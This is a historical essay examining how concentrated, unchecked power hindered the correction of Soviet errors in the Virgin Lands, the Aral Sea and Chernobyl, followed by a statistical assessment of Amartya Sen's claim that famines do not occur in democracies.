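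Three harvests were too few to tell whether the plan was sound. The planners expected only two or three good years in every five. If good and bad years are equally likely, half of such schemes will have at least two good harvests in their first three years by luck alone. The early crops also drew on fertility that had built up under the grass over centuries, so early yields would have been higher than later ones even in average weather.

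Good harvests also weakened the opposition. *Virgin Lands*, from Russia's Periphery, reports that Khrushchev's opponents renewed their criticism each time output fell, but he kept predicting new records. By the time the soil was clearly deteriorating, his main opponents had lost their posts. Malenkov and his allies tried and failed to remove him in 1957, and the party later expelled them, though unlike Vavilov they survived.

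Farms could have slowed the damage by leaving some fields fallow, or unplanted, for a year to recover moisture and nutrients, but the state demanded too much grain to allow it. When yields began to fall, Khrushchev's government reduced the fallow land further. Bare soil blew away, and according to San José State University, the wind storms of 1960 and 1962 were particularly bad, but Khrushchev paid little attention to erosion.

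In 1963 drought struck both the new lands and the traditional grain regions. Kazakhstan's fields averaged 300 kilograms per hectare, compared with 710 over the whole campaign. The harvest did not supply enough seed for the next year, and the Soviet Union had to buy about 10 million tonnes of grain from its political enemies.

The government, however, calculated that the campaign had made a profit of 76 billion roubles on the 44 billion invested in the new lands by 1960. It counted the market value of the grain and tax income but subtracted nothing for lost soil. Wind erosion eventually damaged about 7 million hectares in the Russian part alone, and in some areas the soil's organic matter (humus) fell to a tenth of its original level.

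The campaign partly succeeded, as northern Kazakhstan became one of the world's important grain regions. After 1964 the government improved protection against erosion, and yields in Kazakhstan rose by about a quarter. But the government also kept ploughing land barely suitable for crops. When state subsidies collapsed after 1991, farmers abandoned roughly half of the area. Prishchepov and colleagues conclude that Malenkov's smaller plan would probably have been better.

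### Draining the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea lies in the deserts of Central Asia, on the border between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, flow into it, and none flow out. Its size therefore depends on a simple balance. If the rivers bring in Q cubic kilometres of water a year, and the surface loses a depth e to evaporation (after allowing for rain), the lake settles at an area of

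A = Q / e

From 1926 to 1960 the rivers supplied about 55 cubic kilometres a year, and the surface lost about 0.85 metres, which gives an area of roughly 65,000 square kilometres. That is close to the real one. From 1970 to 1985 irrigation and some dry years reduced the average inflow to 16 cubic kilometres, enough to sustain only about 19,000 square kilometres. A lake that large takes decades to shrink to its new size. Micklin, Aladin and colleagues (2020), in *The Aral Sea*, give these measurements:

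| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salt (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 1971 | 60,200 | 925 | 12 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1989 | 39,734 | 364 | 30 |

In 1939 Usman Iusupov, the head of the Uzbek Communist Party, complained that the Amu Darya emptied its water "without benefit into the Aral Sea". He wanted the water for farmland, according to the historian Lewis Siegelbaum's essay *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. For two more decades irrigation had little effect on the sea. The irrigated area grew from 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960, but as farmers took more water, less of it flooded the river deltas and evaporated there. In the 1960s evaporation could no longer fall enough to offset the water farmers took, but the irrigated area kept growing, to about 7.6 million hectares in 1987. The longest new canal carried water from the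 Amu Darya 1,300 kilometres into the desert, and none of that water reached the sea.

### Did the planners know?

The geographer Philip Micklin reports in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) that Soviet planners in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that the sea would shrink substantially. A number of experts thought this worthwhile because a cubic metre of water would earn far more on a field than in the sea. Some thought it desirable for the sea to shrink to a small pool of brine.

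Micklin cites Soviet publications from 1958, 1967 and 1969, among others. These show what experts argued, but not what the party's leaders discussed in private. The later ones appeared after the sea had begun to shrink, so they may have been written partly to defend a decision the government had already made. Still, together with Iusupov's speech, they make it very unlikely that the shrinkage surprised anyone in charge.

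Its consequences did surprise them. The experts expected the drying lake to leave calcium salts first, which do little harm to plants, and then a hard crust of sodium chloride that would keep the more dangerous salts in place. Some hoped to farm the lake bed. Instead, the toxic salts were present early on and no crust formed. Satellites first detected major salt storms in 1975, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land.

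A few scientists had warned of serious harm, though even they underestimated it, and the planners ignored them. Kun.uz's *Reviving the mega canal* (2025) reports that Shafik Shokin, the president of Kazakhstan's Academy of Sciences, predicted that wind would lift salt from the dry bed and make land uninhabitable for hundreds of kilometres around. But he was arguing for a canal to bring water from Siberia, not for less irrigation.

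Official forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1973 a Soviet institute projected that the Aral Sea's decline would reduce income by 15 to 30 million roubles a year. By 1980 the annual losses along the lower Amu Darya alone were at least 92.6 million, according to United Nations University. In 1975 a commission predicted that the sea would be 46.3 metres above sea level in 1990. The actual level was 38 metres, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*. The commission had assumed irrigation improvements that the government never made.

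The way the state paid for irrigation discouraged saving water. It funded the water ministry according to how much the ministry planned to build, whatever the effect on harvests. It funded cotton farms according to the volume of irrigation and other work they planned, so growing a variety that needed less water would have cut their funding.

### Fish, salt and illness

Fishermen caught 48,000 tonnes of fish in the Aral Sea in 1957. By the early 1980s the water was too salty for 20 of the sea's 24 native fish species, and commercial fishing had ended. By 1980 the shore lay 40 kilometres from the former port of Muynak, whose cannery stayed open for a time using fish from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic oceans. According to Micklin, 60,000 jobs reportedly depended on the fishery in the 1950s. Siegelbaum gives a figure of 3,000 jobs in commercial fishing in the late 1960s, which may be a narrower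 count.

The effects on health are harder to measure. Recorded infant deaths in Uzbekistan rose from 31 per thousand births in 1970 to 46 in 1986, while in Russia they fell from 23 to 19. In Karakalpakia, the region around the Aral Sea's southern shore, the rate was about 60 in the late 1980s. Salt, pesticides and dirty water may all have contributed. Only a third of people in Karakalpakia had piped water, and most villagers in the Aral basin drank from irrigation channels in spring and summer. But United Nations University cautions that nobody can separate these causes precisely, and better recording of infant deaths could also explain part of the rise.

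By then a reversal would have threatened the region's harvest, more than 90 per cent of which came from irrigated land. Keeping the sea at its 1987 size required about 30 cubic kilometres of river water a year, but better irrigation could save only 10 to 22. The planners preferred to build a canal that would bring water 2,500 kilometres from Siberian rivers, mainly to irrigate more fields. Russian writers and scientists attacked the project, and in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which thought it a poor investment, stopped work on it. Scientists, writers and journalists around the Aral also pleaded for help in the national press, but by 1988 the government had done little for the sea itself.

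### Where correction failed

Scientists found Lysenko's mistakes early and reported them repeatedly. Stalin rejected the reports and punished the scientists, and after 1948 hardly anyone could run the experiments that would have produced new evidence.

In the Virgin Lands, good weather and fresh soil hid the decline for several years. After the dust storms, the main obstacle to correcting the error was Khrushchev's unwillingness to accept what the storms implied.

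Before the harm began, the Aral planners knew the lake would shrink and chose to let it, so they did not need reports that it was shrinking. More accurate forecasts of salt and illness might have changed their minds, but they gave little weight to the people who would suffer, and those people had no way to overrule them.

### The American Dust Bowl

The American Dust Bowl happened without a dictator, and it came partly from too little central authority. High wheat prices during the First World War and cheap land drew farmers to plough up the southern Great Plains, and tractors made the work easier. When prices fell, many ploughed even more land to pay their debts. Drought began in 1931, and the wind carried off the bare soil in storms that sometimes reached the East Coast. Each farmer who left soil exposed also endangered the neighbours' fields, and no farmer could make the others stop.

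In *Meaning of Moving Sand*, the environmental historian Frank Uekötter (2015) warns against drawing simple morals from the Dust Bowl. The US government helped cause it by giving land to settlers, and created the Soil Conservation Service in 1935, about four years after the drought began. The Soviet government took roughly as long to change its methods after the storms of 1960. Unchecked power therefore explains little about why people ploughed dry grassland, and perhaps little about how slowly governments responded. But Khrushchev had less excuse, because the American disaster had happened only twenty years earlier.

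Democracies have dried up lakes as well. In 1913, Los Angeles began diverting the water that fed Owens Lake in California, which was tiny compared with the Aral Sea. By 1926 the lake was mostly dry and had become a source of toxic dust. People living beside the lake could vote, but Los Angeles had far more voters.

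## How far did Soviet institutions cause Chernobyl?

The Soviet errors in farming and water did their damage over decades, but on 26 April 1986 a badly designed reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine destroyed itself in about ten seconds. Soviet engineers had known about its most dangerous fault for more than two years.

The two standard accounts, both from a safety advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), divide the blame differently, and judging between them takes some physics. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, put most of the blame on the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, shifted much of it to the reactor's design and to the organisations that had produced and approved it.

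### A reactor that speeds up as it boils

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Power is steady when each split leads, on average, to one more. Engineers measure departures from this balance as reactivity. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

Roughly half a per cent of the neutrons appear several seconds late, and this share, written β, makes a reactor controllable. As long as reactivity stays below β, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a second.

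Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which tubes of fuel and cooling water ran through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The water carries off heat but also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam bubbles, or voids, absorb far fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest. Extra power therefore makes more steam, which raises the power further. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors, water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away.

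The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that the size of the void effect depends on what is in the core. A new RBMK contained about 200 extra absorbers, which soaked up spare neutrons. As the fuel burned, engineers removed them to get more energy from the same uranium. At Chernobyl's first reactor, removing them changed the void effect from −0.16β with 215 absorbers to +4.9β with 39. The fourth reactor, which exploded, had one extra absorber left.

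The designers had calculated that a total loss of water would first add 2β of reactivity and then turn reactivity negative, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed that the loss would add 5β, enough for a runaway reaction.

### Why shutting down could raise the power

To stop the reaction, operators lowered control rods into the core. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons. On most rods, a length of graphite hung below this absorber and kept water out of the channel while the absorber was raised. Popular accounts call these graphite sections "tips". The graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite.

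When such a rod began to descend, its graphite pushed this water out. The bottom of the core then absorbed fewer neutrons, so reactivity there rose well before the rod's absorbing section could reach it. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

Rods that were already part of the way in would start to absorb more neutrons at once, and normally they outweighed this effect. The result therefore depended on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Calculations after the accident gave these results:

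| Margin (rods) | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 | Reactivity falls by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Reactivity is higher for the first eight seconds |

The plant's rules required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. If a crew had discovered a margin of seven and followed this rule, the shutdown could have caused the explosion.

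Low power made a low margin more likely. After a cut in power, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for hours, and operators have to withdraw rods to keep the reaction going. At low power the cooling water also entered the core close to boiling, so a slight rise in power would produce a lot of steam. The designers had not calculated or measured the void effect below half power, and they had set no minimum operating power.

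### The night of 25 to 26 April

The crew planned to run a safety test during a routine shutdown of the fourth reactor. They wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could still power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. In a test the year before, the turbine's power had faded too quickly. At full output the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat.

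| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power |
| 03:47 | Power reaches 1,600 megawatts |
| 14:00 | The crew disconnects the emergency cooling system; the grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops to about 30 megawatts during a switch between control systems |
| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 megawatts, after operators have withdrawn more rods |
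| 01:23:04 | The crew cuts off steam to the turbine, and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms go off as power passes 530 megawatts |
| 01:23:49 | A pressure signal indicates a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The operators feel severe shocks, and the rods stop before reaching the bottom |

The test plan called for at least 700 megawatts, but the crew couldn't get above 200 because there was so much xenon in the core. They went ahead anyway. Half a minute before the test, the reactivity margin was eight control rods. Nobody in the control room knew this. The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. Engineers at another plant worked out the figure afterwards from a magnetic tape.

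According to one reconstruction, power rose about thirtyfold within seconds of the button being pressed, mostly near the bottom of the core. Fuel broke apart, water flashed into steam, and several channels burst. The space around the core could withstand only two burst channels, so the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne lid, which tore open the remaining channels.

It is not certain whether the button started the surge. The IAEA thinks steam had probably already added some reactivity as the pumps slowed, and that the descending rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". A Soviet commission found no rise in power before the button was pressed and could not establish why the operator pressed it. The Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the scientific work on the reactor, compared 13 proposed explanations with the recorded data and rejected all except the effect of the rods.

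### What changed between the two reports

Soviet experts presented their account to the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986 and did not mention the rod effect. INSAG-1 relied heavily on this account and concluded that "a remarkable range of human errors" had combined with features of the reactor that made the errors worse. Some Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data and proposed the rods as the missing mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

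The 1992 report withdrew or weakened several of the charges against the crew:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts against the rules | No such rule existed |
| They ran all eight cooling pumps | No rule forbade this, though some flow rates were too high |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
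| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it made no difference |
| They ran with too few rods in the core | True, but they did not know how this affected a shutdown |

The IAEA still judged the operators severely for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they could not reach the planned power. It traced the accident to a deficient "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, using its own term for the attitudes and habits that put safety first. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain why the culture was deficient.

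Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from the Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted in INSAG-7. Its chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with the staff. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and went to prison for it, thought even this report got important things wrong. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed the report's claim that high coolant flow had brought the water at the core inlet close to boiling. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in the outcome, as did the reactor's designers, whose version the world heard first.

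### Two earlier warnings

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the oldest RBMK, the first reactor of the Leningrad plant, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But within six months a ministry commission was discussing the void effect, and the Kurchatov Institute told the commission that the reactor needed a faster shutdown system. The RBMKs did not get one until after Chernobyl.

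Operators learned little from this. According to Dyatlov's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the limits on the margin were added to the rules because of the Leningrad accident. The rules described them as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not indicate that the emergency shutdown also depended on them.

In November and December 1983, engineers measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors. One was at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other, as the Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* also notes, was Chernobyl's fourth reactor. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after power had fallen to half might add reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangers. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

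In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many control rods could be withdrawn. No more than 150 of the 211 rods could have been fully out, and the others would have had to be at least half a metre in. The institute never imposed the limit, which would still have allowed margins of only three to five rods, and it didn't explain the limit's purpose to operators. So Chernobyl's managers had been told that a restriction was planned, and some engineers had presumably seen the measurements, but the control room staff still believed that the emergency button would always stop the reactor.

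The IAEA reports a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Soviet commission contradicts itself on whether the designers understood the danger. In one place it says they had realised its full extent, and in another that they never calculated the possible consequences and did not see that the faults could lead to disaster. The second version is more plausible, because a designer who expected an explosion is unlikely to have let a simple precaution lapse. The main technical remedies were not hard to devise, since the authorities announced them within six weeks of the accident.

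### Designers who judged their own work

Soviet rules required designers to list every way a reactor broke the safety regulations and to get the regulator's consent. They listed none for Chernobyl's fourth reactor, and the regulator approved their report. The commission later found that the design broke at least nine articles of the nuclear safety rules. Until 1984 the regulator was a division of the Ministry of Intermediate Sized Machinery. That ministry, whose vague name hid its main business of nuclear weapons, was also responsible for the reactor's design.

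Much the same happened after the accident. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who headed a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, that the core's design was to blame, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of the month experts at the Ministry of Power had also pointed to the control rods. In June Alexandrov chaired two meetings of a government council that blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. He was in effect judging his own institute, and the council's conclusion shaped the account Soviet experts gave in Vienna.

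Production targets also mattered. The ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor for Chernobyl in 1968, but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain, even though the planning documents had rated it the worst of three options on engineering and economics. Because the grid depended on these plants, the designers had the system lower the power in a controlled way in most emergencies rather than trigger a full automatic shutdown.

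According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the plant skipped some commissioning tests so that the fourth reactor could start up before the end of 1983 and count towards that year's energy production target. The turbine test should have been part of commissioning. IChemE also retells a story from 1986 in which a project manager was reprimanded for questioning the deadline for another nuclear plant in front of ministers. He is said to have muttered, "We lie and teach others to lie." His words could also describe the harvest reports of 1958.

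The role of secrecy is harder to isolate. Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. The IAEA attributes this to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, which could reflect deliberate concealment or neglect, though concealment is easier to see elsewhere.

### The delay, and the number of deaths

The authorities told the public very little at first. In Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people about three kilometres from the reactor, residents spent the Saturday of the explosion shopping and playing outdoors. Buses evacuated them on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the accident. The Soviet government made its first public announcement on Monday evening, after monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. On 1 May, crowds in Kiev marched in the annual parade.

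A day and a half is not exceptionally slow for emptying a town. After the much smaller release at Three Mile Island in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor took two days to advise pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. But Americans had heard about that accident on the first morning and could decide for themselves whether to leave. Around Chernobyl, parents who had not been warned kept giving their children milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer in people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas, though few of them had died. A prompt warning about milk would have prevented some of these cases.

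The IAEA counted 31 deaths among plant workers and emergency crews in 1986, and 203 people with acute radiation sickness. Later deaths are much less certain, because cancers caused by radiation look like any others. INSAG-1 estimated that cancers among the 135,000 evacuees would rise by at most about 0.6 per cent over 70 years. If a quarter of the evacuees would have developed cancer anyway, that is at most about 200 extra cases. For most of the European Soviet Union, it estimated a rise of about 0.03 per cent, and no more than 0.15 per cent. On the same assumption, that is about 75 extra cases per million people, and no more than 375. The total would be much larger than among the evacuees, but nobody could detect it in health statistics.

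In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. Projections for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. All these projections were calculated by multiplying estimated doses by a risk derived largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of whom received their radiation in an instant. The projections differ mainly because some include hundreds of millions of people who received tiny doses, and it is uncertain how much harm such doses do.

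### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a warning that never reached the operators. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

In September 1977 a valve of this kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a senior engineer at the company noted that operators there had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, he urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it issued none. These valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and it had not told its customers.

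The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the American regulator had disregarded earlier warnings too. Congress had set up the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in 1974, partly to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. But one of the agency's members told the President's Commission that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

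Japan had a free press and regular elections, but its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could black out the plant.

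Any large technical organisation may ignore a near miss, get too close to its regulator or put output before safety. These faults were more extreme in the Soviet Union because one ministry could design a reactor, approve it and investigate its failures, and no court, newspaper or rival party could make it publish what it found. The American commission on Three Mile Island reported seven months after the accident and criticised both the manufacturer and the regulator. Soviet citizens waited almost five years after Chernobyl for a comparable report, and by then Gorbachev's reforms had loosened state control of publishing.

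The Three Mile Island accident released very little radioactivity, partly because the reactor had a strong containment building. Chernobyl had only partial containment, although designers abroad had widely adopted full containment by the 1970s. Public scrutiny may have helped make Western designers more cautious, but the two accidents are hard to compare. Chernobyl's RBMK reactor could explode in a way that Three Mile Island's could not, and the Soviet commission thought that nobody had done enough research to say how much a containment building would have helped.

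Unchecked authority probably contributed more to the secrecy before and after the explosion than to the mistakes made that night. An open inquiry into the Leningrad accident would have given Chernobyl's operators a better chance of learning why they needed to keep rods in the core. Even then, they might not have learned it. American engineers and regulators were free to publicise what had happened at Davis-Besse, but Three Mile Island's operators did not hear about it in time.

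## Do famines occur in democracies?

The accident at Three Mile Island happened in a country with a free press and an elected Congress. For famine, the economist Amartya Sen claims a much better record for democracies. As a child he witnessed the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people under British rule. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, writes that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an "independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

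1. Famines are easy to prevent if a government seriously tries. The victims are poor people who have lost the means to buy food, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example by hiring them for public works.
2. Elections and opposition parties punish a government that lets people starve.
3. Independent newspapers report early where people are going hungry.
4. A democratic government therefore learns of the danger in time and acts.

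Sen's argument relies on both information and incentives. Of the four steps in correcting an error, newspapers help with detecting and reporting the harm, and the fear of losing office pushes leaders to accept the reports and reverse the policy.

A country can have a fairly free press without being a democracy. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) gives the example of Nigeria in 1973, which had an authoritarian government. Newspaper coverage of a drought in the north prompted many Nigerians to send help.

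China had no opposition parties, free newspapers or multiparty elections during the Great Leap famine. Sen argues that this is why the government's policies "remained uncorrected for three full years". He overstates slightly in saying that nobody criticised the policies, since Peng Dehuai did so in a private letter. But no newspaper or rival party could take up Peng's case.

After the Leap had failed, Mao made half of Sen's argument himself. He said that without democracy leaders have "no understanding of what is happening down below". He wanted better reports from below, but he did not offer anyone the power to remove him.

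### Counting famines

Raffael Hueberli's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* (2025), an essay for the World Peace Foundation, sorts 22 African famines by type of government:

| Type of government | Famines |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy (no meaningful elections) | 13 |
| Electoral autocracy (elections that are not free) | 8 |
| Electoral democracy (competitive elections, weaker institutions) | 1 |
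| Liberal democracy (full democratic institutions and the rule of law) | 0 |

These counts could arise even if the type of government made no difference, provided that most African countries were autocracies most of the time. To compare the risks, one has to divide the number of famines under each type of government by the number of country-years (years summed across countries) under that type. Hueberli gives a total of about 2,500 country-years since independence, but doesn't break that down by type of government.

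Suppose democracies of both kinds made up a fifth of all country-years. If every country-year carried the same risk of famine, about four of the 22 famines would have happened in democracies, and the chance of seeing one or none there would be about 5 per cent. If democracies made up only a tenth of country-years, that chance would be about a third. The absence of famines in liberal democracies is even weaker evidence. If they made up a twentieth of country-years, they would have avoided all 22 famines by chance about one time in three.

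*Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) covers 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000, and its data allow an estimate of the rates. The working paper, later published in *World Development* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2009), counts a country as democratic if it scores above 6 on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10. Slightly less than a third of its 2,304 country-years were democratic, so the rates below are approximate.

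| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | about 760 | about 1,540 |
| Famines with recorded deaths | 9 | 26 |
| Famines per 1,000 country-years | 12 | 17 |
| Average deaths per famine | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Average without the deadliest famine | 17,000 | 25,000 |

If the type of government had no effect on how often famines happened, about 11 or 12 of the 35 famines would have occurred in democracies. Nine did, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

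Famines in autocracies killed more people on average, but one famine accounts for most of the deaths in each group. The Bangladesh famine of 1974 killed about 1.5 million people, 70 per cent of the deaths in the autocratic group. The 1988 famine in southern Sudan killed about 250,000, roughly two-thirds of the deaths in the democratic group. The sample excludes North Korea because it lacks data on other variables. At least 600,000 people probably died in the famine there between 1995 and 2000, so including it would widen the gap.

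Plümper and Neumayer then estimated how famine deaths vary with political rights, allowing for income, civil war, rainfall, population, food aid and the share of people affected. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of political rights goes with about 54 per cent fewer deaths. To test how much errors in the death counts matter, they randomly changed about 15 per cent of the counts by up to half, and repeated this a thousand times. The estimate stayed between 47 and 59 per cent.

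That test may be too lenient, since published estimates of deaths in North Korea alone range from 600,000 to 3.5 million. The result is also weaker when the Polity index replaces political rights, and in a simpler version of that model it is indistinguishable from zero. Democracies probably lose fewer people to famine, but 35 famines, 23 of which killed fewer than 1,000 people, are not enough to show how large the difference is.

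### Free expression

In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), famine specialist Alex de Waal plots famines against a score for freedom of expression, from 0 to 1. He finds that very few happened in countries that scored above the average for their region. In a selected group of countries, the famines he plots at scores of 0.5 or more each killed fewer than 100,000 people, except in southern Sudan.

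De Waal's charts do not control for war or wealth, and censorship can be a result of famine as well as a cause. He reports that authorities almost everywhere try to stop or manipulate the monitoring systems meant to give early warning of famine. A government deliberately starving a region has a reason to keep reporters out.

Sen says India's famines continued under British rule until independence in 1947, then "disappeared suddenly" once the country had multiparty democracy and a free press. De Waal's list of famines fits this claim less well, since it has none in India between 1906 and 1943, under colonial rule, but two after independence, in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1973. The stronger evidence for Sen is that no Indian famine since 1947 has come close to the three million deaths in the Bengal famine of 1943.

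### Why an elected government might do nothing

Sen assumes that an elected government always loses more support by letting people starve than by saving them. Plümper and Neumayer point out that relief loses support too, because buying food for the hungry raises prices for everyone else, and taxpayers have to fund public works.

Suppose a drought threatens 5 per cent of voters, and the government cares only about votes. If it does nothing, it loses all of these voters and the 4 per cent of other voters who care enough about the victims to change sides, which is 8.8 per cent of the electorate in total. If it sends food, it loses 10 per cent of the unaffected voters over higher prices and taxes, which is 9.5 per cent of the electorate, so it lets people starve. If the drought threatens 10 per cent of voters instead, the government loses 13.6 per cent of the electorate by doing nothing and 9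 per cent by sending food, so it sends food.

An autocrat faces a similar choice but depends on a smaller group. He can compensate the landowners and merchants whose support he needs and leave everyone else hungry. Democratic leaders have too many supporters to single out as easily, so they are more likely to help everyone affected.

Foreign food aid makes relief cheaper for both kinds of government, since local taxpayers don't have to fund it. Plümper and Neumayer find that aid reduces deaths about four times as effectively in democracies, for a given share of people affected. This supports their account. But their model also qualifies Sen's claim, because it predicts substantial deaths even in a democracy if a famine affects 16 per cent of the population and no aid arrives.

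### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

In 1966 drought struck Bihar, a poor Indian state of about 50 million people. Nine of its 17 districts produced less than half their normal amount of food. In the worst-hit areas, one survey found people eating about 1,450 kilocalories a day. Farmers who worked their own land averaged 1,840, and labourers 1,210. That fits Sen's own description of famine, in which some groups lose much more of their access to food than others.

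Registered deaths suggest that the death rate was above normal by 1 per thousand in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths in a population of 50 million. But many deaths went unregistered, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna think these records can neither establish nor rule out a large death toll. They put more trust in the figures for infants, whose death rate rose most in the districts with the worst drought.

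The survey figure for the worst-hit areas is lower than the average of about 1,770 kilocalories that Kasahara and Li found in Chinese counties during the Great Leap, yet the recorded death rate in Bihar rose far less. The survey may have understated what people ate, the registers may have missed many of the dead, or relief may have reached the hungriest people in time.

Sen and Jean Drèze list Bihar among several threatened famines that "did not materialize". But Drèze, writing alone in 1990, found "precious little evidence" for the common claim that nobody had starved there.

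The politics of the crisis are easier to establish than the death toll. The Congress party governed both India and Bihar, but the national leaders thought the state government incompetent and at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. The state government would not declare a famine before the 1967 elections. It lost, and its successor declared one on 20 April. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it had asked for, and most of it came from the United States.

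The drought in Bihar was widely known, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. The approaching election gave politicians a reason to deny the famine, but it also let voters replace them with people who admitted it. This took months, but nobody in China was able to remove Mao.

The political scientist Olivier Rubin studied Bihar alongside Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Malawi had an elected government, but the state was weak, relied on foreign donors and had almost no freedom to change its economic policies. In Niger the government denied that there was a famine and did little about it. De Waal notes that some researchers attribute this neglect to the victims' lack of political influence.

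In a passage quoted by Kofmel (2009), Rubin argues that an autocrat might mobilise food faster than an elected government, which has to bargain with other parties and may trade relief money for votes on unrelated matters. He concludes that in theory "the democracy hypothesis is not convincing". His own comparison of countries also found no consistent link between democracy and how often famines occur. This fits the rates calculated from Plümper and Neumayer's data, where the two types of government differ more in deaths than in the number of famines.

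An unchecked ruler can act fast, as Rubin says, but speed helps only if the ruler wants to act. In 1958 Mao's government reorganised the whole countryside into communes within a year, but did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960.

### What counts as a famine, or as a democracy?

Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends partly on the word "substantial". Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) leaves out events that killed fewer than 1,000 people, and finds only three famines in democracies between the 1860s and 2016. All three are doubtful:

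- The first, from 1878 to 1880, was on St Lawrence Island, a remote part of Alaska whose Yupik inhabitants had little contact with the rest of the United States.
- The second was the 1988 famine in southern Sudan, which was in the middle of a civil war.
- The third was in Maharashtra in 1972–73, where researchers disagree about whether death rates rose at all.

Bihar is not on this list. If the official death records are even roughly right, it passed the threshold many times over.

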